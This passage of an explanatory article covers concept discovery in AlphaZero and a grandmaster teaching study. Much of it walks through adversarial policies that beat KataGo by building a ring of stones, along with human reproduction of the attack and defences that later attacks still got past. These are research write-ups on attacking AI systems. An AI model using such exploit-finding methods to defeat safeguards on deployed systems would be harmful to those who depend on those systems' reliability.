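AlphaZero's choice of openings also developed differently from that of human players. The earliest recorded human games nearly all open with the king's pawn, and players adopted other first moves over the centuries. AlphaZero began with every first move about equally likely and narrowed its choice. Separate training runs ended with different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, Black has two main replies that many players now consider equally good. Two of four runs gave about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two gave nearly as much to the other. A run's strong preference therefore partly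 reflects how that run happened to go, and someone who studied only one run might mistake it for a discovery about chess.

Probe accuracy usually levelled off or fell about halfway through the network, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of what the later layers compute. The concepts they tested all came from people, so this method could not find an idea that nobody had described.

### A concept as a direction

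Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas. They define a concept as a unit of useful knowledge with the irrelevant parts removed, and they searched for concepts that explain a plan of several moves. In one of their positions, most players would continue an attack by using a rook to capture a pawn near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and begins to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This is slow and eases the pressure on the king, but it's the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

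AlphaZero's tree search supplies examples of good and bad plans. It contains the line of play AlphaZero prefers and many lines it rejected, and the network has activations for every position in each. Schut and colleagues look for a list of weights v, one per activation, that scores the preferred line above a rejected one. Such a list is called a direction, because it points towards some combinations of activations and away from others. They choose v to

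minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the corresponding list for the rejected line. The product v · z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small forces most weights to zero, which makes the direction sparse. The method searches for the simplest combination of activations that is at least as high in the preferred line as in the rejected line at every step.

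Suppose a layer had only three activations. At two successive steps, they are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) in the preferred line, and (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) in the rejected line. The first activation is 0.6 higher in the preferred line at both steps, and neither of the others is higher at both. The direction (1, 0, 0), which uses only the first activation, therefore separates the two lines. Since (0, 0, 0) would also satisfy the inequalities, the calculation must also require a minimum gap.

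The real layers have 16,384 activations, and many directions could separate a single pair of lines by chance. The researchers therefore add inequalities for other rejected lines, including some that branch off from the preferred line a few moves later. They also reverse the inequality to look for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of its network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. An idea that distinguishes the two versions probably appeared late in training.

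The researchers concentrated on two late layers of the network because AlphaZero's games seemed to produce more varied activation there than human games did. They fed 17,184 positions from each source through the network and counted the independent patterns of activation each set produced. In one layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and grandmasters' games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. In the other, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544, a difference of about 3%. An independent pattern need not be a chess idea, and AlphaZero's network trained on games like its own, so it may represent them in finer detail. The counts are a reasonable guide to which layers to study, but weak evidence of superhuman knowledge.

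### The two filters

Many of the directions found this way fit only one position or describe something people already know. The first filter keeps directions that can be taught to a weaker network. For each candidate, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, picking the latest one that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Selecting students this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.

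They trained the student to match the finished program's policy on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned the concept faster from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 further steps of self-play to reach.

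This test shows that the prototypes are useful lessons. It is weaker evidence that each set teaches one separate idea. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on the random positions, so the prototypes may just be richer examples of good chess.

The second filter compares each direction with human games. The researchers took the main patterns of activation from grandmasters' games and tried to rebuild the direction by combining them. They did the same with the patterns from AlphaZero's games and calculated

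novelty = error with human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns

A direction passed only if this value was positive for every number of patterns they tried. This second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A concept is novel here if human games represent its direction less well than AlphaZero's games do. Grandmasters could still know the concept but rarely get the chance to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky for a person to play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty to people is partly subjective, since any description in words will resemble ideas that already have names.

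### Four grandmasters

The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. All four have won world championship titles of some kind. Kramnik had also worked on the earlier study, so he, at least, knew AlphaZero's style well.

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position and described their thinking. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its main lines of analysis. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and third phases, and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives time limits of two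 hours, one hour and two hours for the three phases. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, which seems to count the first set twice because it was shown again with solutions.

The scores, with "correct" meaning AlphaZero's move, were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
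| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's later score as 44%, which matches 7 of 16, and the 2025 version still lists the gain as six points, so the 15 may be a misprint for 16. If so, the later total is 24 of 52, or 46%, which makes no practical difference.

Every grandmaster improved, and together they found 11 more of AlphaZero's moves than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

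### Learned and unlearned concepts

The best-documented example comes from a concept on which one grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. In chess notation, letters name the board's columns and numbers its rows, so 9.Bg5 means that White's ninth move puts a bishop on g5. The grandmaster had chosen 9.Be3, a natural move that develops the bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. Black can attack the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This leads to the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

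Black's pawn on h6 makes a queen sacrifice work. The line continues 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's other knight then jumps to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen by the bishop behind it. A player would normally save the queen, but AlphaZero takes the knight, lets Black capture the queen, and recaptures with its bishop. It has given up a queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a pawn and a knight and bishop worth six together. White has no immediate win but stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

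In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king many moves later. Players learn not to open lines towards their own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful, because it also stops a Black knight from reaching a good square, but called the later pawn advance "not natural". In both puzzles, a quiet move improves White's position and prepares an unusual sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what else the puzzles have in common.

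According to the Lichess post, a missing concept probably doesn't explain the first puzzle. Grandmasters already know that it can help to provoke a pawn into advancing, and there is an ordinary reason to do it here, because a pawn on h6 weakens a plan that Black would otherwise have on that side of the board. In this view, the grandmaster may have missed 9.Bg5 by overlooking the capture on g4 four moves later or misjudging the position after it. AlphaZero would then have calculated better without knowing anything that the grandmaster didn't.

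The rise from 0 to 2 can't settle this, because someone with a steady 25% chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least two out of four about 26% of the time. A more direct test would show grandmasters the queen sacrifice with the pawn on each of the two squares and ask which side is better. If they judged both positions correctly, difficulty with calculation would be the more likely reason they missed the move.

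The preprint also describes a concept that its grandmaster did not learn. The key moves in the concept's two examples are White pawn moves, 33.g4 in one position and 18.a4 in the other. These pawns stand on opposite wings, so imitating one move would not help the player find the other. The player has to recognise what the surrounding plans share, which is hard to do from four examples mixed in with those of other concepts. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking and differences in difficulty as possible influences on the scores, and with four puzzles in each set, luck could produce the same result. A player who learned nothing and had an even chance of solving each puzzle would score lower the second time in 36% of cases.

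### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one, but they also describe the average gain as statistically significant. They report a gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of the error from chance) of 0.12. Those figures would almost rule out luck, but the standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the standard error describes the spread across these 13 concepts, it should be at least 0.3 for an average gain of 0.85.

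A rough calculation from the totals gives a more modest result. If the grandmasters had learned nothing, a gap as large as the one between 13 of 52 and 24 of 51 would appear about 3% of the time. This figure allows for some luck in how the puzzles were divided between the sets, since the split was random. The overall improvement is therefore probably real, but the results for individual players are much less certain. Five of the 11 extra solutions came from the first grandmaster, whose score started at zero and so could not fall.

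The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the study had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers compared the student networks with networks trained on random AlphaZero positions, but they did not run the equivalent comparison with people. A control group could have spent the same hour on AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions. If that group had improved as much, the particular concepts would have contributed nothing.

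That outcome is quite plausible, because after an hour of watching AlphaZero retreat its queen or sacrifice material, a player knows that the expected answer is often the strange-looking one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but argue that top players should be harder to influence in this way because they routinely look for hidden ideas. Even so, a grandmaster who found none of AlphaZero's 12 moves at first could have improved a lot just by learning what kind of move was usually correct.

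Unequal difficulty between the puzzle sets matters most for results on individual concepts. Each grandmaster received different concepts, so nobody can check whether another player also found the later set easier. Giving two players the same concept, with the puzzle sets in opposite orders, would largely solve this problem. The researchers preferred to cover more concepts, which was reasonable because world champions have little time and nobody knows in advance which concepts people can learn.

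Using AlphaZero's move as the correct answer has the same weakness as grading Go professionals with KataGo, since a player who learns the engine's mistakes scores higher. The positions were also ones where two superhuman versions of AlphaZero's network disagreed, so some moves marked wrong may have been nearly as good as the right ones. AlphaZero assumes the best reply, while a person can choose a slightly worse move that is harder for an opponent who is tired or short of time to answer. A better score therefore shows closer agreement with AlphaZero, and the study did not test whether the grandmasters then won more games.

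Still, four players who were already among the best in the world learned something useful from AlphaZero's network through examples alone. Their comments suggest that they found the ideas worthwhile. One called a plan "something new", and another idea was described as very nice but hard to spot.

### Explaining the ideas in words

The discovered concepts come without descriptions. To help interpret a concept, Schut and colleagues worked out how strongly it was connected to concepts that already have names. The concept behind 9.Bg5 was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Such links help, but they are not enough for a coach to teach from. In video games, researchers have gone further and written out strategies as programs that people can read.

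In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) use language models to explain chess moves. They score an explanation by whether its ideas apply to new positions. The models do poorly when simply asked to explain a move, because they tend to describe what is visible on the board instead of ideas that apply elsewhere. Their method, BinProp, looks for properties that appear after one move but not after the alternative. Schut and colleagues' method relies on a similar contrast, but BinProp gives its results in ordinary language.

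One example is a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, in which Anand pushed a pawn to d4 but Stockfish rated c4 higher. BinProp nearly tripled the models' average score without any extra training, and also found useful ideas in Go, draughts and shogi. The score measures whether an explanation generalises, not whether reading it improves a person's play. Testing that would require a study like the one with the four grandmasters.

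### Human concepts in deeper layers

McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts become no easier to read, or even harder, in AlphaZero's later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a much steeper decline in another network. They tested six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). One of their three kinds of probe, which adapts the sparse directions of Schut and colleagues, usually recognised the concepts with 80–85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, its accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65% (guessing would give 50%). They conclude that the network's processing starts out human-like and becomes "alien".

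This network learned by copying Stockfish 16, not by reinforcement learning. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the winning chances after every legal move, 15.3 billion estimates in all. The network learned to predict them without playing against itself. It chooses a move by rating every legal one and playing the best, with no tree search. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. If human concepts do fade in this network, self-play cannot be the reason, and the result is not direct evidence about AlphaZero.

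The decline could also have a less dramatic explanation. The network has to end with an estimate of how good one move is. Once it has used the information about a knight outpost, it doesn't need to keep that information in a form that a probe can read. Low accuracy in a late layer is therefore compatible with the concept having shaped the answer. High accuracy in an early layer may also mean little, because the early layers are close to the raw description of the board. McGrath and colleagues ruled out this problem for many concepts by testing a network with random parameters, but Lomasov and colleagues report no such baseline. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports a different pattern in another chess network, where the weight on most concepts fluctuated in the early layers and settled in the middle ones, and signs of looking ahead emerged late. The deeper layers of a chess network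 may therefore be doing a different job without becoming less human in any useful sense.

Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings no longer help. Strong players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, the sparse direction's accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. The paper describes the drop as 10–20% across all methods, but for the sparse directions it ranged from 4 to 11 percentage points. With only 40 examples per concept, each position changes the share recognised by 2.5 points.

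Lomasov and colleagues report that the network's play falls from grandmaster level to nearer that of an amateur in Chess960, which changes the starting arrangement of the pieces. They interpret the drop as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of understanding principles. Ruoss and colleagues had argued that memorisation could not explain its strength, since nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The two findings are compatible, because positions from ordinary games are new in detail but have a familiar structure that comes from their shared starting arrangement.

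## Go: the capture pattern that beats superhuman programs

KataGo has a weakness that an opponent can exploit starting from an empty Go board and using only legal moves, whereas the chess network's play gets worse only after someone rearranges the pieces, as in Chess960. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found the weakness by training a second program to beat KataGo.

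### How a ring of stones dies

Go players place stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid and never move them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two side by side have six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces and the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group that its owner can no longer save is dead. Players normally leave dead enemy stones where they are, because removing them would waste moves.

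In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, more than ten times what it needs to play at a superhuman level. White, the attacking program, opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, in one quarter of the board, White started a small square group that was dead by normal standards. White played most of its other stones near the edges, so Black took the centre.

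From move 74 onwards, White slowly surrounded the black stones in the top left. These stones came to form a single connected ring around a small white group, so White pressed on them from both inside and outside. Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with simple moves and won by a huge margin. After that move, Black could not save the ring or recover, though the game continued for another 109 moves. According to the team's Go expert, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves.

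In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The ring is so large that losing it decides the game. In six sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker beat KataGo playing without search by 106.5 to 137.5 points.

### An opponent trained on one target

The attacking program, an adversarial policy, was trained much as KataGo was, except that it played against a KataGo with fixed parameters instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's parameters. Its tree search chose its own moves in the usual way, but when KataGo was to move, it ran KataGo's network and sampled a reply from the network's move probabilities. The search therefore explored the replies KataGo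 was likely to play, which were not always the best ones.

The adversary started with random parameters, so it would have lost nearly every game to full-strength KataGo and learned very little. The researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest network playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

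In their first, less interesting attack, the adversary took one corner and scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules in use, an area that still contains enemy stones earns no points, so KataGo lost. Two people would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, so some critics dismissed the result as a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules, and that they had switched off its options for human-style scoring. Still, the attack failed once KataGo had even 32 visits per move, and a simple ban on early passing stopped it completely.

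The researchers then repeated the training against a KataGo patched with this ban, and the new adversary found the ring. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The finished adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games against a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games against ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Because the sample is small, the true win rate in the last setting could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

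In ten lost games from an earlier stage of the attack, the researchers also found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits instead of 1,600, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

The later adversary learned to leave more moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself, an average of 8.4 compared with 6.4 in games with less search. KataGo's search is unlikely to follow a line that far when the network rates every position along it as safe.

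Against people, the adversary plays at about a novice's level. A member of the research team who was a novice at Go beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games against the public in a month on the KGS Go server and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank. Under the Elo formula, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would make it about 620 Elo points stronger than KataGo. The researchers estimate that KataGo, with only 512 visits, is over 600 Elo points stronger than the top-ranked human player. Adding the two leads would wrongly rate the adversary at least 1,200 Elo points above the best human player.

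### People can learn it

Training the adversary took a lot of computation, but a person can learn its pattern and use it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, did this after studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on KGS. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap large enough for a professional to beat practically any human or machine.

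Pelrine places a small group where the program will surround it, then surrounds the ring of stones the program has formed. He has to make the capture certain before the program starts to defend, and he must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The method doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, so a person can adapt it to whatever the program plays.

The pattern also works on other programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and *Human games* records that he won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits. *Vision transformer* reports that other people have used the pattern against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Sai and Golaxy. The trained adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, mostly because its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its new opponent's. A novice would normally win none of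 these games.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Rings are very rare in ordinary games. David Wu, KataGo's developer, bases his explanation on this rarity in a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo was using a convolutional network, in which each layer updates the information about each point on the board from the points around it. To judge a long group, the network has to pass information about liberties from stone to stone. The simplest way to do this is to add up, at each stone, the information arriving from its neighbours.

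This simple method of counting liberties can give the right total for a line of stones. In a ring, the count comes back to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again. It might count six or nine liberties for a ring that has three, and so judge the ring to be very safe. Wu estimates that the simple method works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. He was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right.

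The best evidence for it comes from pairs of nearly identical positions. Wang and colleagues changed or moved one or two stones so that the ring was closed in one position and open in the other, without changing the best move or which groups would live or die. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. In layer 26 of the network, a few of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board) differed between the two positions across the whole board. This difference disappeared when the ring was open in both positions.

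These comparisons show that the closed loop itself causes much of the error, but not that the network counts liberties twice, because another faulty method could also fail on loops. Wu added liberty counts to KataGo's input because Go programs sometimes misjudged very large groups, so miscounting current liberties can't be the whole explanation. The network may instead misjudge how many liberties the ring could gain, or whether it has the two enclosed spaces that would keep it alive.

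Rarity alone doesn't explain why KataGo fails on rings and people don't, because people rarely meet rings either. People probably succeed because they learn the definition of a liberty as beginners and can apply it to a group of any shape. A player worried about a ring traces it by eye and counts each empty point once. KataGo's network was never given the definition as a rule. Its training only required a calculation that predicted the results of its training games, and a shortcut that fails on rings was good enough for that.

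Self-play then makes the mistake hard to correct. Suppose a ring appears in a training game. Both sides use the same network, which rates the ring as safe, so the opponent doesn't attack it and the owner doesn't defend it. The ring survives to the end of the game, and the final result seems to confirm that it was safe.

Theory gave some reason to expect KataGo to be harder to exploit, because certain idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In those forms, each player repeatedly works out the best possible reply to everything the opponent has done so far. KataGo's training falls short of this because it improves only on moves that its own search examines.

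### Three attempts at a defence

If a lack of examples caused the problem, adding examples should fix it. From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from positions with rings. Wu selected these positions from the adversary's games and spent hours adding contrasting cases, such as the same ring with more or fewer liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6% of its games against the newest KataGo without search, and none of 50 games at 32 visits.

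Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. It still built rings, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so it had adapted to the new KataGo more than it had improved in general.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested three defences more thoroughly. They first tested KataGo's own approach, using networks from December 2023 and May 2024 that had trained on ring positions for much longer.

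They then trained the defender until it could beat the current adversary, trained the adversary until it could beat the new defender, and alternated like this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the defender's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The team accepted that this might weaken the defender in ordinary play.

The last defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of passing information from neighbour to neighbour. If Wu's explanation depended on convolution, the transformer should have evaluated rings correctly.

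The table gives the results of new attacks on each defence, with the original attack for comparison. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
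| Ring positions (December 2023) | "Gift", no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions (December 2023) | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions (December 2023) | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions (May 2024) | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
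| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many stones open to capture | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

We can't use these figures to rank the defences, because a better attack may exist for any of them. The May 2024 KataGo had trained on more ring positions than the December 2023 version, yet it lost more often at 65,536 visits, possibly because it faced a better attacker.

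The defences made attacks harder. The attack that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won almost none at 4,096, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo at that level. But the attacks still took fairly little computation to train. The 81% attack used less than 5% of the defender's training computation, and the one that still won 42% at 65,536 visits used 26%. A human expert could also copy several of the new attacks.

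To a human player, the new rings hardly differ from the old ones. They vary in size, position and the shape of the small group inside, but the defence is about as easy to find in every case. The nine-round defender had trained against a series of variations and still lost to a new one. Training on more examples corrected KataGo's judgement of those examples but did not teach it a rule that covers all rings.

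The gift attack causes a different kind of failure. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could immediately take one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules of Go forbid, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because KataGo had trained with this rule and its input marks the forbidden moves. The gift would have gained nothing even if the recapture had been legal. After an adversary found this weakness, KataGo's developer also added examples of it to the training positions.

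The transformer's defeat is evidence against any explanation that depends on convolution, but the test was limited. The team trained the transformer for only 563 processor-days, while the adversary had already trained for 2,223 before it began to specialise in this opponent, so the attack took a lot of compute. The transformer was also weaker than KataGo, needing 32,768 visits to play as well as the best people. Longer training or a deeper network might have removed the vulnerability. Even so, at 512 visits the transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Another team, which Tseng and colleagues cite, combined convolution with a transformer and found that the combined network was more resistant to ring positions but still vulnerable.

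Because convolution looks less likely to be the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, the other main feature that all these programs share. This is reasoning by elimination, and they allow that the fault could lie in deep learning more generally. A more convincing test would be to train the same network against varied opponents, including some that look for its weaknesses, as DeepMind did for StarCraft, and then see whether the rings still work.

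The researchers are more hopeful about defense against any single, unchanging adversary, which a program can learn to beat with little computation. In the arms race, the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. If researchers could generate new attacks much faster, a defender might eventually train against enough of them to resist the whole family.

KataGo has changed since those tests. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental support for training transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has now released transformer networks and that they make fewer misreads in complicated fights. This is little evidence that they handle rings better, because the KataGo that lost to the original attack was already far stronger than any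 person in ordinary fights, and the transformer that Tseng's team trained also lost to rings. Testing whether the new networks are still vulnerable would require training a new adversary against them.

### Do these positions matter?

A Go player could reasonably object that two sensible players would almost never produce these positions. They look absurd, and the attacker gives up most of the board to reach them. People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their program did.

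The objection is mostly right for somebody analysing an ordinary game, because a fault that appears in fewer than one case in a thousand will rarely spoil the advice. But in a competitive game the opponent helps to choose the positions, so the fault's rarity in normal play offers no protection against an opponent who knows about it. Pelrine could steer a top program into a ring in nearly every game he played.

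KataGo's years of public use without a known failure were also weak evidence that it was reliable, because its opponents in those games were people trying to play good Go. The adversary was rewarded only for beating KataGo. Training its first attack, which was based on passing, took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

KataGo is still superhuman in ordinary play, though Shin Jin-seo beat it in 2026 without using the ring. A program can be superhuman in this sense without being better than people in every position. Tseng and colleagues propose a separate standard, under which a program is "human-robust" if it never makes a game-losing blunder that a person would have avoided. None of the programs they tested met this standard, including those trained specifically against rings.

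Someone who studies with KataGo can allow for its mistakes in ring positions, because a closed loop of stones is easy to spot and its liberties are easy to count by hand. The gift attack is much harder to anticipate. Before an adversary found it, a user would have had no reason to check the positions where it works.

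## Go: Shin Jin-seo against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He won by ordinary play, without using the ring, but he began every game with a two-stone handicap, a head start meant to make games between unequal players close. The result helps to estimate how much stronger KataGo is than Shin, which games without a handicap can't do well when one side wins nearly all of them.

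The games took place in a television studio in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move throughout. KataGo also could not compute during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the second game. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news brief, gives the hardware as four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards. Press reports do not name the network version, so it's unclear whether Shin faced an older convolutional network or one of KataGo's new transformers.

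### What two stones are worth

In an even game, Black moves first and White receives about 7.5 points in compensation. In a two-stone game, Black places two stones before White's first move, and White receives only half a point, which prevents a tie. White therefore gives up one move, plus compensation worth about half a move. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, values this handicap at 18 to 18.5 points. 羊城晚报 gives a value of about 17.

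The handicap's effect on the chance of winning depends on who is playing. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) gives Black a 99% chance at the start, which is evidently an engine's estimate. But according to Morse, professionals win only about 10% of their casual two-stone games against the Chinese program FineArt.

Both figures can be right, because the 99% applies if Black plays like an engine from then on, while the 10% applies to people who have one minute per move to protect the same lead. This matters to anyone who studies with KataGo, because the program may rate a position as nearly won even though a strong professional would usually lose from there against it.

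### The three games

The results come from reports published on the day of each game: *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) for the first, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) for the second, and *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) for the third. The last column assumes that Shin started 18.5 points ahead.

| Game | Moves | Result | Points of his lead that Shin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
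| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | All 18.5 or more |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo's second stone approached a corner from an unusual distance. Morse, recalling an interview with Shin, says Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves that would exploit him instead of the best moves. Shin played too cautiously at first, then overcorrected and lost a fight he started in the centre.

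Shin may have read too much into that stone. Morse had the same suspicion when he saw it, but he says the organisers had turned down the setting that makes KataGo play this way. 羊城晚报 describes a wider problem for people who play engines. When an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent tends to assume it has already worked out the consequences, and can then back away from a move that was simply a mistake.

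In the second game, Shin wanted to give KataGo fewer chances to catch up. He chose the "flying dagger", a corner sequence of up to about 50 moves that professionals have studied with engines for years. If both sides play it correctly, neither gains much, so Black keeps the lead while a large part of the board fills up. KataGo gained 14 points over the whole game. If 50 of the 290 moves were neutral, it gained about one point every 17 moves over the other 240. At that rate, the sequence saved Shin about three points in a game he won by 4.5.

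Morse's explanation is that KataGo rated the sequence as very hard for its opponent and could not account for Shin having memorised the answers. The claim about difficulty is doubtful. Unless the handicap setting was on, KataGo did not account for what a weaker player finds hard, so it would have rated the sequence as roughly even and had little reason to avoid it. The claim about memorisation is right whether or not the setting was on, because nothing in KataGo's search represents an opponent who has learned 50 moves by heart.

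KataGo attacked in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that for a while he thought he would lose. But DoNews reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 89%. He steadied himself, found the right move and protected his remaining lead through the endgame. The game lasted about four hours and 50 minutes. 천 notes that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though he did so after receiving a two-stone handicap.

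In the deciding game, KataGo changed its opening, and both sides mostly took territory without a large fight. Shin built a framework and attacked from it at move 80, according to Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. Morse was astonished by the 11.5-point margin. He says that when professionals do beat FineArt with two stones, they usually win by 0.5 or 1.5 points.

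### How KataGo plays from behind

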